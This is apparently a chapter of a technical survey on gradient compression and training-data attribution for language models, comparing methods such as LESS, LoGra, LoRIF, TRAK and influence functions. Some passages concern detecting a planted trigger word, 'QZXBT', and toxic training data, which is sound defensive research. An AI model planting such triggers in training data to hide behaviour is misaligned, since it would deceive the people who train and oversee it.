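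CountSketch compresses a gradient without storing a projection matrix. It randomly assigns each parameter a sign and one of k buckets, and each bucket stores the sum of its signed gradient entries. A hash function computes the bucket and sign from the parameter's position, so neither has to be stored, and each gradient entry requires only one addition. Parameters that share a bucket cause errors, but the random signs make these errors zero on average.

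Kachler and colleagues measured how well CountSketch preserves the rankings from uncompressed adapter gradients in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With 8,192 buckets, the rank correlation was 0.955 for individual queries and 0.980 after averaging each training example's scores over all queries. With 65,536 buckets, the figures were 0.974 and 0.991.

The improvement for individual queries is smaller than the theory suggests. If projection noise were the only source of disagreement, eight times as many buckets should have raised the correlation from 0.955 to about 0.99. Something else, perhaps rounding, must also have affected the rankings. Kachler and colleagues add that larger models need larger sketches for the same accuracy. The error doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so this is probably because the true cosines lie closer together in larger models.

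### A capture that missed the behaviour

Keeping only part of the gradient is simpler than projecting it, but it can silently discard the part that matters. Nautiyal made this mistake in an early version of the experiment with the planted word "QZXBT". The code flattened the model's parameters into one list and kept the gradients of the first 65,536. These covered only about the first 43 rows of the word-embedding matrix, and the planted word's tokens were in later rows.

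The mistake may have been hard to notice from the scores alone. The model uses the same matrix for input embeddings and output predictions, and a prediction error produces some gradient for every word in the vocabulary. The captured entries would have varied between examples, even though they contained no information about the embeddings of the planted word. Nautiyal concludes that results from such a capture neither support nor refute an attribution method.

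The corrected version applied CountSketch with 65,536 buckets to the whole gradient. It takes the same amount of storage, but every parameter contributes. A weak signal in a few parameters can still be lost in the noise from all the others.

### LESS: adapter gradients with an Adam correction

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) combined random projection with adapter gradients to choose fine-tuning data for language models. For a short warmup, they trained LoRA adapters on a random 5% of the candidate data for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the adapter gradient had less than 2% as many entries as the model had parameters. They then projected this gradient down to 8,192 numbers using a random matrix of +1s and −1s.

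The score is a variant of TracInCP:

LESS(z, z′) = Σ_i η_i cos(Γ_i(z), g_i(z′)),

where g_i(z′) is the test gradient at checkpoint i, and Γ_i(z) is the update that Adam would make if it trained on z there. To calculate that update, LESS combines the example's gradient with Adam's running averages from the warmup. The correction has to come before the projection because Adam rescales each parameter separately, while projection mixes the parameters together. For a target task with several examples, LESS averages their gradients before taking the cosine. If the task has several subtasks, each candidate keeps its highest score on any of them.

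Xia and colleagues use cosine similarity in LESS because averaging the loss over tokens gives long responses smaller gradients. A dot product therefore strongly favoured short responses and selected worse training data. However, the cosine normalizes the Adam update, not the gradient itself. With Adam's usual settings, nine tenths of the weight in that update goes to the running average of past gradients, which is the same for every candidate. This average can dominate the update when a candidate's own gradient is small. Two examples whose gradients point in the same direction can therefore get different scores because their gradients differ in size.

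For about 270,000 candidates, the stored gradients took 17.7 GB, which matches 8,192 two-byte numbers per candidate at each of four checkpoints. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, but they can be reused for many target tasks, and comparing them with a new task took less than a minute.

Xia and colleagues tested these choices by fine-tuning Llama 2 on the top-scoring 5% of the data and averaging its scores on three benchmarks. The average was 46.0 with a random 5%, 47.8 when they selected data using one checkpoint, and 49.3 when they used four. All projection sizes from 1,024 to 8,192 did better than random selection, and larger ones did better still. Without the warmup, the average was only 46.2, but the researchers also had to use the formula for plain gradient descent in that test, because the original model came without Adam's running averages.

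The added complexity doesn't always help. In the toxicity tests by Kachler and colleagues, LESS took more than three times as long as a plain gradient-similarity baseline, and its average precision was 0.03 higher on one pool and 0.07 higher on the other. When the task was to find texts that state a given fact, the two methods had nearly the same recall, but the baseline had the better reciprocal rank, 0.836 compared with 0.767.

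### LoGra: compressing the two factors separately

LoGra, a 2024 method for language models, uses the outer-product form of a linear layer's gradient to project the gradient without computing it in full. One random matrix shortens the input h, another shortens the error signal d, and the outer product of the shortened vectors is the compressed gradient. For a text with many tokens, LoGra sums these small matrices over the tokens. Pruthi and colleagues described the same two-sided projection for fully connected layers in 2020.

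For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an ordinary projection of the gradient to 4,096 numbers needs a matrix with about 69 billion entries. Two-sided projection can produce a result of the same size by shortening d and h to 64 numbers each and taking their outer product. Its two projection matrices have 524,288 entries in total.

However, the error can be much larger than the 1/√4,096 = 0.016 expected from an ordinary projection of the same size. For a single token, the compressed cosine is the product of two cosines, one between inputs and one between error signals, each estimated from only 64 numbers. If two examples have error signals in the same direction but unrelated inputs, the true cosine of their gradients is zero, but the estimate has an error of about 1/√64 = 0.125, which is eight times larger. In practice, a gradient adds up many tokens and layers, so some of this error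 averages out.

LoGra was developed for influence functions, which also weight the compressed gradients by curvature, but its compression works equally well with Grad-Dot or Grad-Cos.

### GraSS and FactGraSS: discarding entries first

GraSS saves computation by keeping only some of the gradient's entries and then applying a sparse projection similar to CountSketch. FactGraSS adapts the idea to linear layers by discarding entries of d and h before multiplying them, so it doesn't have to build the full gradient.

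The error from keeping a random subset of gradient entries depends on how widely the similarity is spread over the parameters. Suppose we keep a random 1% of the entries and multiply the resulting dot product by 100. If millions of entries contribute small amounts to the full dot product, the estimate will be close. If a single entry contributes everything, the estimate is zero 99% of the time and a hundred times too large otherwise. The estimate is correct on average in both cases, but in the second it is useless for ranking examples. Random selection is safer than keeping the first 65,536 parameters because it doesn't exclude whole parts of the model, but it can still miss a behaviour that depends on only a few parameters.

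In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) applied FactGraSS and LoGra to a music generator with three stages, which produce increasingly detailed audio tokens. They checked whether the scores depended on the generated music at all. The table gives the average absolute correlation between the scores for two different queries. A value near 1 means a method returns almost the same ranking for every query.

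| Stage | FactGraSS | LoGra | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.374 |
| Coarse | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.997 |
| Fine | 0.663 | 0.272 | 0.736 |

FactGraSS and LoGra scores varied with the query in the semantic and coarse stages, but in the fine stage FactGraSS gave similar scores to the same segments for most queries. The better results in the other stages may come from curvature weighting rather than compression. A low correlation between scores for different queries doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero, and projection noise can lower it in the same way. On a smaller music model, this measure ranked four attribution methods in the same order as LDS, but neither FactGraSS nor LoGra was among them.

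### LoRIF: storing low-rank factors

LoGra's compressed gradients can still fill a large disk. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces them further by approximating each layer's compressed matrix with an outer product uvᵀ and storing only u and v. For a 32-by-32 matrix, this means storing 64 numbers instead of 1,024. LoRIF finds the best-fitting factors with a few rounds of power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. For each layer, the dot product of two approximated gradients is (u·u′)(v·v′), which can be computed without rebuilding the matrices.

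Keeping several pairs of factors gives a closer approximation but takes proportionally more storage. Li and colleagues found it better to keep one pair and use the storage for a larger projection. Quadrupling the number of entries in the projected matrix only doubles the length of its factors, and this change improved LDS more than keeping four times as many pairs.

They compared LoRIF with LoGra on models of up to 70 billion parameters, using 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for the largest. For GPT-2 small they measured LDS. For the larger models they measured how many percentage points one extra training step on the top-ranked examples added to the probability of the query's target text. The times are for a batch of 487 queries on GPT-2 small and 1,000 on the larger models.

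| Model | Method | Accuracy | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | LoGra | 0.214 | 143.7 GiB | 56 s |
| GPT-2 small | LoRIF, larger projection | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s |
| OLMo 3 7B | LoGra | 0.546 | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo 3 7B | LoRIF, same projection | 0.495 | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo 3 7B | LoRIF, larger projection | 0.986 | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus 70B | LoGra | 0.177 | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
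| Apertus 70B | LoRIF, larger projection | 0.391 | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

The two OLMo rows with the same projection come closest to isolating the effect of storing factors. Storage fell by a factor of 20, and accuracy fell by about 9%, which is within the reported uncertainty. LoRIF also simplifies the curvature calculation, which may account for part of the drop in accuracy. In a separate timing test on GPT-2, loading the stored gradients took 96% of LoGra's 211 seconds, and storing factors alone cut the total to 11 seconds.

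On the larger models, the accuracy measure covers only the next training step, so it doesn't show whether the top-ranked examples influenced the original training run. Li and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of leave-one-out retraining for 50 examples in a small GPT-2 task. The rank correlations were 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra, so the extra compression did not visibly reduce accuracy in this test.

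Unlike random projection, keeping only the largest factors introduces a systematic error. Suppose a text's gradient in one layer has a main component of length 3 and a perpendicular component of length 1 that comes from a few unusual words. The main component contains 90% of the squared length, so a single pair of factors keeps it and drops the smaller one. A test gradient along the smaller component has a true cosine of 0.32 with the text's gradient, but the estimated cosine is zero. Averaging cannot recover the missing part. This error could matter for trigger words in a long response.

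### Searching the stored gradients

Once the training gradients are in storage, answering a query requires only the test gradient, compressed in the same way. To use several checkpoints, one can join the compressed gradients from all of them into a single vector:

x(z) = [√η_1 R g(z; θ_1), …, √η_m R g(z; θ_m)].

The dot product x(z)·x(z′) then estimates the TracInCP score. For GAS, one scales the compressed gradient from each checkpoint to length one before joining the gradients. Either way, using m checkpoints instead of one multiplies both the storage and the time to compute the training gradients by m. For a million examples with 4,096 numbers per checkpoint, ten checkpoints take 82 GB.

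The simplest search compares the query with every stored vector. For a million vectors of 4,096 numbers, this takes about 4 billion multiplications, which a GPU can do in well under a second if the vectors are in memory. When they are on disk, reading them takes most of the time, but a single pass can serve a batch of queries. LoRIF took 36 seconds for 1,000 OLMo queries, but one query alone would take more than 0.036 seconds because it would still require reading all 81 GiB.

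Pruthi and colleagues suggested using an approximate nearest-neighbour library to avoid comparing the query with every stored vector. Such libraries typically group similar vectors in advance and search only the groups closest to the query, so they can miss some good matches. Nearest-neighbour search works most directly with cosine scores, because among vectors of equal length, the one nearest the query also has the highest cosine. A very long vector can have the highest dot product with the query despite being far from it, so ranking by dot product requires a library that supports it. Searching with the negative of the query vector finds opponents.

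LoRIF's compact storage makes this kind of search harder because its score multiplies two dot products in each layer and adds the results, instead of taking a single dot product between stored vectors. Rebuilding the matrices would solve the problem but undo the compression. Pruthi and colleagues had the same problem when they considered storing compressed versions of d and h separately.

Kachler and colleagues trained an encoder to imitate gradient rankings. Its smallest version produces ordinary vectors of 512 numbers, and they suggest nearest-neighbour search over such vectors as future work. But a learned compression can fail on unfamiliar data in a way that random projection doesn't. When they trained the encoder on one instruction dataset, its rank correlation with the gradient scores was 0.60 on that dataset and 0.06 on ordinary web text.

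### Combining projection with selection

An accurate projection also preserves the original gradient's faults. This is why random projection did worse than a few well-chosen components in the retrieval test by Hinterleitner and colleagues.

Their comparison of computing time is less informative about projection in general, because the smallest projection they report a time for is unusually large. It kept 1% as many numbers as the model has parameters, or about 12 million per gradient, and took 158 GPU hours. LESS keeps 8,192 numbers per gradient. With 12 million, the error in a cosine is only about 0.0003, far smaller than most uses require, so timing a projection of ordinary size would have been more useful.

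Selecting components was faster partly because Hinterleitner and colleagues stored only dot products between pairs of texts they had chosen in advance. A new query would therefore require recomputing the training gradients. Storing the selected gradients would still take a lot of space. One MLP matrix in their model has 16.8 million entries, so a million gradients for that matrix alone would take 34 terabytes at 2 bytes per number.

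It is therefore better to select first and then compress. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Follow the Gradient*, using a version of LoRIF without the curvature correction, which leaves plain gradient similarity. They used only the last four transformer blocks, so backpropagation could stop there. They reduced each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix and then to 64 stored numbers. If each block has seven weight matrices, an example takes 1,792 numbers, or about 3.6 KB at 2 bytes each. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

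To choose these settings, Reddy and colleagues tested whether similarity to the training data could predict which maths problems a model would newly solve after training. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a newly solved problem scores higher than one that isn't. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, where chance is 0.5, and took about 92% less time than the version without this restriction. Two blocks gave 0.65, and six or eight did little better than four. Changing the projection size hardly affected the result.

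Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger projections greatly improved accuracy. Curvature may explain the difference, because a curvature correction needs many directions to stay distinct after compression, while a plain dot product needs only enough dimensions to keep the noise low. The maths test can't settle the question because its AUC was only 0.684, so most of the errors probably come from sources other than projection noise.

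## When first-order similarity matches or beats influence functions

In experiments, influence functions are not consistently more accurate than Grad-Dot and TracIn, even though they require much more computation and account for how the rest of the training data constrains the model's parameters, which Grad-Dot and TracIn ignore. Which kind of method does better depends on how long the model trained, how well researchers can estimate its Hessian, how much damping they add and what they want the scores to predict.

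### Damping connects the two scores

With damping λ, the influence function becomes

g(z′)ᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ g(z).

The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, each with its own curvature h. If the training and test gradients have components a and b along one of these directions, that direction adds ab to Grad-Dot and ab/(h + λ) to the damped influence function, where λ is the damping term. Damping hardly matters in directions where h is much larger than λ, but the divisor is close to λ where h is much smaller. When λ is far larger than every h, all directions have nearly the same divisor, so the influence function ranks examples as Grad-Dot does.

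In the two-example regression problem at w = 0, the damped scores of A and B are 12.5 + 2λ and 3λ, both divided by λ² + 9.5λ + 6.25.

| Damping λ | Score of A | Score of B | B's score divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 12.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 1.41 |
| Grad-Dot | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

Above λ = 12.5, B ranks first, as it does under Grad-Dot. The order changes only when the damping exceeds both of the Hessian's curvatures, which are about 8.8 and 0.7. B's long gradient lies almost entirely along the high-curvature direction, and light damping shrinks that component relative to the low-curvature one far more than heavy damping does. A damping of 0.01 would be negligible here, but it could be heavy in a model where most curvatures are close to zero.

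### If training continues

Wei and colleagues derive both scores by asking how the test loss would change if training continued from the final model without a given example. They approximate the total training loss near the final parameters with a Taylor expansion and add a penalty (λ/2)‖Δ‖² on the size of the parameter change Δ, because the expansion is accurate only for small changes.

If the expansion stops at the first-order term, the best change is Δ = −G/λ, where G is the sum of all training gradients. Leaving out z removes g(z) from G, so the parameter change differs by g(z)/λ and the test loss differs by Grad-Dot divided by λ. Keeping the second-order term replaces 1/λ with (H + λI)⁻¹, which gives the damped influence function if the model has converged. In this derivation, damping limits how far training can move the parameters, whereas most work introduces it only to make the Hessian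 invertible.

They then measured how well each method's scores match the effects of actual further training. They used small networks on four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a BERT model on SST-2, which contains film-review phrases labelled by sentiment. They left out one training example at a time, using 100 examples for the tabular models and 50 for the others, and averaged each effect over 100 random orderings of the data. For each test example, they computed the cosine between the measured effects and a method's scores, which reflects the scores' sizes and signs as well as their order.

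Grad-Dot was among the best methods at the start of further training, but its agreement with the measured effects declined as training went on. Influence functions computed with iterative solvers held steady or improved, but never reached Grad-Dot's peak. On Folktables, a dataset for predicting income from census records, one of them overtook Grad-Dot after Grad-Dot had declined. When Wei and colleagues used Adam to further train the tabular models, the results were broadly similar, except that Grad-Dot peaked after a few epochs on Folktables and the influence functions also declined on the two regression datasets.

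The two-example problem shows the same pattern. Suppose training continues from w = 0 on the average loss, with a learning rate of 0.01, and we leave out one example's loss term while the other keeps its factor of ½. For the first 12 steps, leaving out B raises the test loss more than leaving out A. From the 13th step on, leaving out A raises it more. Grad-Dot therefore ranks the two examples correctly for the first 12 steps, and the undamped influence function ranks them correctly after that.

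Grad-Cos was generally worse than Grad-Dot in these experiments. One reason is that Grad-Cos divides by the length of the training example's gradient. The Taylor expansion has no such division, because a gradient twice as long changes the parameters twice as much. In the example, leaving out B has about 1.5 times the effect of leaving out A after one small step, but Grad-Cos gives B half A's score.

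Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 for every method. On SST-2, nearly all the measured effects were close to zero. The same two phrases, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", had the largest effects for almost every test phrase, so the cosine there mostly reflects whether a method gives those two high scores. Wei and colleagues also continued training BERT with AdamW, while the Taylor expansion assumes that the parameters move along the gradient. This mismatch may have lowered the agreement further. On CIFAR-10, the measured effects included many more large positive values than large negative ones, and their distribution was closer to that of the Grad-Cos scores than to that of the Grad-Dot scores.

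These results don't necessarily carry over to retraining. When Wei and colleagues retrained the models for the two regression datasets from scratch, leaving out one example at a time, the scores from every gradient-based method were nearly uncorrelated with the effects of removal.

### Models that have not converged

The switch after 12 steps also shows why a model that stopped early can favour gradient products. Suppose an example's gradient and the Hessian stay constant for K training steps. Extra weight on the example pushes the parameters by η g(z) at each step, and every later step shrinks the earlier pushes by a factor of 1 − ηh along a direction with curvature h. Adding up the pushes multiplies ab for that direction by

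(1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ) / h.

For a single step, this weight is η in every direction, which gives Grad-Dot. With many steps it approaches 1/h, as in the influence function, provided that ηh is between 0 and 2. It approaches this limit sooner in steep directions, while flat directions keep the weights of a gradient product for much longer. In the two-example problem with η = 0.01, the formula ranks A ahead of B from the 14th step, one step later than the exact calculation.

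Comparing this expression with 1/(h + λ) shows that a damping of λ acts roughly like training for 1/(ηλ) steps. The match is loose, since λ = 12.5 corresponds to 8 steps in the example rather than 13. Still, it suggests that heavier damping can make sense for a model that has trained only briefly, besides stabilizing the computation.

SOURCE, introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, builds on this kind of calculation. Exact unrolling follows an example's effect through every later step, so it needs the parameters from all of them. SOURCE instead divides the run into segments and assumes that gradients and curvature keep the same statistical distribution within each one, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. SOURCE can then calculate the effect with a formula much like the influence function,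 and six checkpoints were enough in the experiments.

Segments are most useful when a model trains on different datasets in stages, as when a language model is pretrained and then fine-tuned. An influence function computed on the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, but the model may have partly forgotten the first. SOURCE can instead estimate an example's effect during the stage that used it and carry that effect through the later stages. TracIn can also restrict its sum to checkpoints from one stage, but it doesn't account for how later training changes the effect. Grad-Dot at the final model doesn't assume an optimum, but it can't separate the stages.

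SOURCE outperformed existing attribution methods in tests on regression, image and text classification, and language modelling. Its advantage was clearest for models that had not converged and models trained in several stages. The tests measured LDS and checked whether a model retrained without the top-ranked training examples misclassified a test example, so they compared the methods on how data affects the trained model. The results suggest that curvature is useful even for models that haven't converged, as long as the method doesn't assume they have.

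### Rough estimates of the Hessian

Large networks have too many parameters for an exact Hessian, so most "influence function" results depend on an approximation. A common starting point is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the loss's curvature but treats the network's output as linear in the parameters. As a result, it has no negative curvature with the usual convex losses.

The true Hessian of a neural network can have negative curvatures, which can make influence scores unstable when combined with damping. With λ = 0.01, a direction with a curvature of −0.009 gets a weight of 1/0.001 = 1,000, ten times the weight of a completely flat direction. If the curvature is −0.011, the weight is −1,000, so a tiny error in the estimate can reverse the direction's contribution to every score. Wei and colleagues found that the iterative solver LiSSA consistently performed worse with the true Hessian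 than with the Gauss–Newton matrix.

LiSSA also appeared to do worse on larger models. Conjugate gradient, another iterative solver, was too slow for CIFAR-10 and SST-2. EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature with products of smaller matrices, matched or beat LiSSA on Folktables, CIFAR-10 and SST-2 but was worse on the other three datasets. Grad-Dot's lead on the larger models may therefore partly reflect bad curvature estimates, and the results can't show how well an accurate influence function would have done on those models.

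DataInf, a fast method developed for fine-tuned models, makes the problem easiest to see. It works on one layer at a time and approximates the curvature by the average of the outer products of the training gradients. Inverting that average is expensive, so DataInf inverts the matrix for each training example separately and then averages the inverses. The resulting score for a layer is

(1/λ) [ g(z′)·g(z) − (1/n) Σ_i (g(z′)·g_i)(g_i·g(z)) / (λ + ‖g_i‖²) ],

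where g_i is the gradient of training example i. The first term in the brackets is Grad-Dot for that layer, and the sum is the correction for curvature.

Because DataInf averages a separate inverse for each example, its correction is much too weak when many gradients point in different directions. Suppose a tenth of the training gradients lie along one direction and have a squared length of 10, while the others are perpendicular to it. The average curvature along that direction is 1. With λ = 0.01, the direction should have a weight of 1/1.01, or about 0.99, compared with 100 for a flat direction. DataInf instead averages a weight of 0.1 from the tenth of the examples that lie along the direction with a weight of 100 from the other nine tenths. The result is about 90, so DataInf barely corrects for a direction that should count about a hundredth as much as a flat one.

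The measurements agree with this calculation. In the further-training experiments, DataInf's scores typically had a cosine above 0.95 with Grad-Dot's and, like Grad-Dot's, matched the measured effects well at first but less well later. The shortcut is less harmful with only two training examples, and in the regression problem it ranks A above B for any damping below about 6.7. Still, a good result for DataInf on a large model supports Grad-Dot more than it supports second-order methods.

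### TRAK and the effect of retraining

Park and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for including curvature. Their method, TRAK, first replaces the trained network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. A binary classifier then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output. An established formula, based on a single Newton step, estimates the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. TRAK applies a simplified version of this formula to randomly projected gradients.

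Let φ_i be the projected output gradient of training example i, let Φ be the matrix with these vectors as its rows, and let p_i be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For one trained model, the score for a test example with projected gradient φ(z′) is

φ(z′)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i (1 − p_i).

The product of the last two factors is the projected loss gradient with its sign reversed, so without the matrix inverse, the score would rank examples the same way as Grad-Dot on projected gradients. The inverse of ΦᵀΦ is the curvature correction that made TRAK's scores vary more between pieces of music in the earlier comparison. TRAK then averages over several models trained on random halves or other subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero.

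"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" compared the methods by linear datamodeling score (LDS) on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a question-answering dataset. TracIn, influence functions, GAS and similarity of hidden representations all did much worse than TRAK. TRAK came close to datamodels while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. Datamodels fit attribution scores directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained models.

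The ordering is similar for a music generator trained on piano performances. Han and colleagues list LDS results from the *dattri* benchmark of 0.318 for TRAK with ten models, 0.149 for TracIn, 0.112 for Grad-Cos and 0.089 for Grad-Dot. Part of TRAK's advantage comes from averaging over ten models, which removes quirks of individual training runs. A fair test of curvature alone would also average Grad-Dot over the same ten models.

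Park and colleagues also ran a removal test on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They removed the top-ranked training examples for each of 100 image–caption pairs, retrained ten times, and measured how far the similarity between the image and its caption fell.

| Examples chosen by | 50 removed | 400 removed |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.06 | 0.11 |
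| TracIn | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Removing 50 examples chosen by TRAK had a larger effect than removing 400 chosen by either of the other methods. A preference for plausible-looking examples is unlikely to explain this, because the nearest neighbours in CLIP's representation look more like the target than TRAK's choices do. One target caption described "a couple of animals" and didn't mention the giraffes in the picture. CLIP similarity returned pictures of giraffes, while TRAK returned pictures of other animals whose captions contained the same phrase.

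Yet TRAK approximated further training poorly in the experiments of Wei and colleagues, who suggest two reasons. They had only the final model, so they had to use TRAK without an ensemble, and they measured the effects of further training, whereas Park and colleagues measured those of retraining. The second difference matters a great deal because retraining on a subset lets the remaining examples compensate for the missing ones from initialization onward, and curvature describes how they do so. LDS also changes a large part of the training set at once, so the effects are easier to distinguish from the variation between runs than the effect of leaving out one example. A developer deciding which data to include in the next training run has more reason to use TRAK or SOURCE than someone checking how a finished model would respond to a few more steps.

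### Badly chosen settings

An influence function can also lose because researchers used the wrong damping. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng et al., 2025) varied the settings of several attribution methods and measured LDS on image classifiers and GPT-2. For an influence function computed by conjugate gradient, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Grad-Dot could therefore beat the influence function at the lower damping and lose to it at the higher one, on the same model and data.

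The LDS often rose with damping to a single peak and then fell. Very heavy damping gives the same ranking as Grad-Dot, so a peak at intermediate damping means that a well-tuned influence function predicts retraining better than Grad-Dot does. The rise before the peak shows that too little damping can remove much or all of that advantage. In the further-training experiments, agreement also increased with damping, and 0.01 did better than 0.001. But further training starts out close to Grad-Dot's prediction, so that increase doesn't show which damping best predicts retraining.

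The best damping also depends on the size of the random projection. Park and colleagues found that TRAK's LDS fell when they projected to more dimensions, and could not explain why, since a larger projection preserves the gradients better. By default TRAK uses no damping. If 5,000 training gradients are projected to 8,192 dimensions, at least 3,192 directions have no training gradient in them, so ΦᵀΦ has no inverse. Even with fewer dimensions than gradients, some directions contain so little data that the inverse greatly magnifies their noise. Wang and colleagues found that with 8,192 dimensions TRAK did badly at low damping but reached a higher LDS than smaller projections once they tuned the damping.

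Tuning by LDS requires retraining the model many times, which defeats the purpose of a fast approximation. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a rule that needs only the trained model. Let F be the average outer product of the training gradients and b the gradient of the model's output on a test example. For k = 1, 2 and 3 they compute

t_k = bᵀ (F + λI)⁻ᵏ F b,

and choose the λ for which t₂/√(t₁t₃), averaged over some test examples, is closest to 0.5.

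The ratio is the cosine between a vector derived from the test gradient and the same vector after multiplication by the damped inverse. Very heavy damping leaves the vector's direction almost unchanged, so the ratio is close to one at the Grad-Dot end of the scale. At a ratio of 0.5, curvature turns the vector by 60 degrees. In six experiments, the rule generally did much better than no damping and in many cases came close to the best possible LDS. Setting λ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues of F was much less reliable. The theory behind the rule gives only a condition under which more damping would help, and checking half of that condition still requires retraining. The threshold of 0.5 comes from the experiments, and 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

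The choice of checkpoint also matters. For a small network on MNIST, scores from the fifth epoch had the highest LDS, but the same choice did badly for a ResNet-9 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. For some methods, LDS fell with longer training, which Wang and colleagues couldn't explain. First-order methods have fewer settings, which is an advantage when there are no resources for tuning, but they still have some. The TracIn baseline in this study used the last ten checkpoints, although Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling quickly.

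### Curvature or normalization

Comparisons on language models are complicated by the fact that some first-order methods normalize the gradients and many influence functions don't. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on several practical tasks. The toxicity task hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. A harder version added conversations in which an assistant responds safely to a toxic prompt. In the fact task, methods had to find training texts that supported a statement. Jiao and colleagues replaced some names in these texts with wrong ones, for example Google for Microsoft, so that shared words would be less useful for finding them.

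The table shows results for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The toxicity columns give the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Recall and reciprocal rank are defined as in the earlier comparison with Influcoder.

| Method | Toxicity | Toxicity, harder version | Facts, recall | Facts, reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.465 | 0.786 |
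| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | 0.475 | 0.785 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 | 0.881 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 | 0.839 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 | 0.807 |
| Hidden states | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 | 0.758 |

DataInf is again almost indistinguishable from Grad-Dot. EK-FAC improves on Grad-Dot in every column and ranks a relevant fact near the top more often than any other method here. But Grad-Cos, which scales the gradients to length one, brings a larger improvement in the other three columns. On Pythia, another model with a billion parameters, EK-FAC has no advantage over Grad-Dot on the fact task and is slightly worse on the harder toxicity task. Grad-Cos is better than both throughout.

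The advantage of first-order methods here comes mainly from normalization. EK-FAC's scores still grow with the length of the training gradient, so they can favour the same outliers as Grad-Dot. No method in the comparison combined a curvature estimate with normalization, as relative influence does. TrackStar, a method for pretraining data, uses a Hessian approximation, a correction for the optimizer and normalized gradients. Jiao and colleagues cite it among earlier work that found cosine similarity more stable than dot products in language models. Measuring what curvature adds would require comparing Grad-Cos with a normalized influence function that uses the same projection and tuned damping.

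Normalization mattered even more on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where the reciprocal rank in the fact task was 0.303 for Grad-Dot and 0.970 for Grad-Cos. Jiao and colleagues could not run DataInf or EK-FAC at that size. For large models, a normalized gradient product may therefore be the only gradient-based option unless someone compresses the gradients first.

Grad-Cos does better than Grad-Dot here and worse in the further-training experiments because the two tests measure different abilities. Predicting the size of an effect requires estimating how far each example moves the parameters. A method can find toxic texts or relevant facts just by separating the right kind of example from the rest, and a few examples with very large gradients can badly distort the top of the ranking.

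### Tasks that reward similarity

Some tests favour first-order methods because similar examples count as correct answers whether or not they affected the model. The identical class test, in which Grad-Cos scored far higher than the influence function, is a clear example. The toxicity task partly shares this weakness, because every unsafe conversation in the training set counts as a correct answer, even if it had no measurable effect on the model. Similarity of hidden states, which can't measure an effect on training, beat every gradient method on both versions of the task for the Llama 3.2 model. On the easier version, it scored 0.989 for the eight-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.567 for Grad-Cos.

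In the harder version, where the harmless data included safe answers to toxic prompts, gradient methods and hidden states all lost accuracy because they often ranked these answers among the most unsafe examples. This suggests that they respond partly to the toxicity of the prompt. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize harmful content, hardly changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. Someone who only wants to remove toxic text is better off with such a classifier. Attribution can still help when no classifier exists for the unwanted behaviour.

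Data selection is a fairer test in one respect, because it involves training on the chosen examples. However, it doesn't settle the contest either. When Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three target tasks, examples chosen by Grad-Cos or LESS gave no better average results than random ones on any of them:

| Data chosen by | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BBH) |
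|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Grad-Cos | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Weighted hidden states | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |

The three random selections differed from one another by up to 1.5 points, so the smaller gaps mean little. LESS had improved results for Llama 2 in its original tests, which used a different data pool. In pretraining a one-billion-parameter model, Grad-Cos beat random selection by 0.83 points at an early stage and 0.43 points later. Word overlap gained nearly as much at the early stage and the same amount later, while Grad-Cos took about eleven times as much computation. None of these selection experiments included a second-order method.

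The difference between a relevant example and an influential one is clearest in a fact-tracing experiment by Park and colleagues. They fine-tuned mT5, a language model with 300 million parameters, on short texts and tested how well each method found the texts that stated a given fact. The reciprocal rank was 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn. BM25, which measures word overlap and doesn't use the model, did best on this measure, with a score of 0.77.

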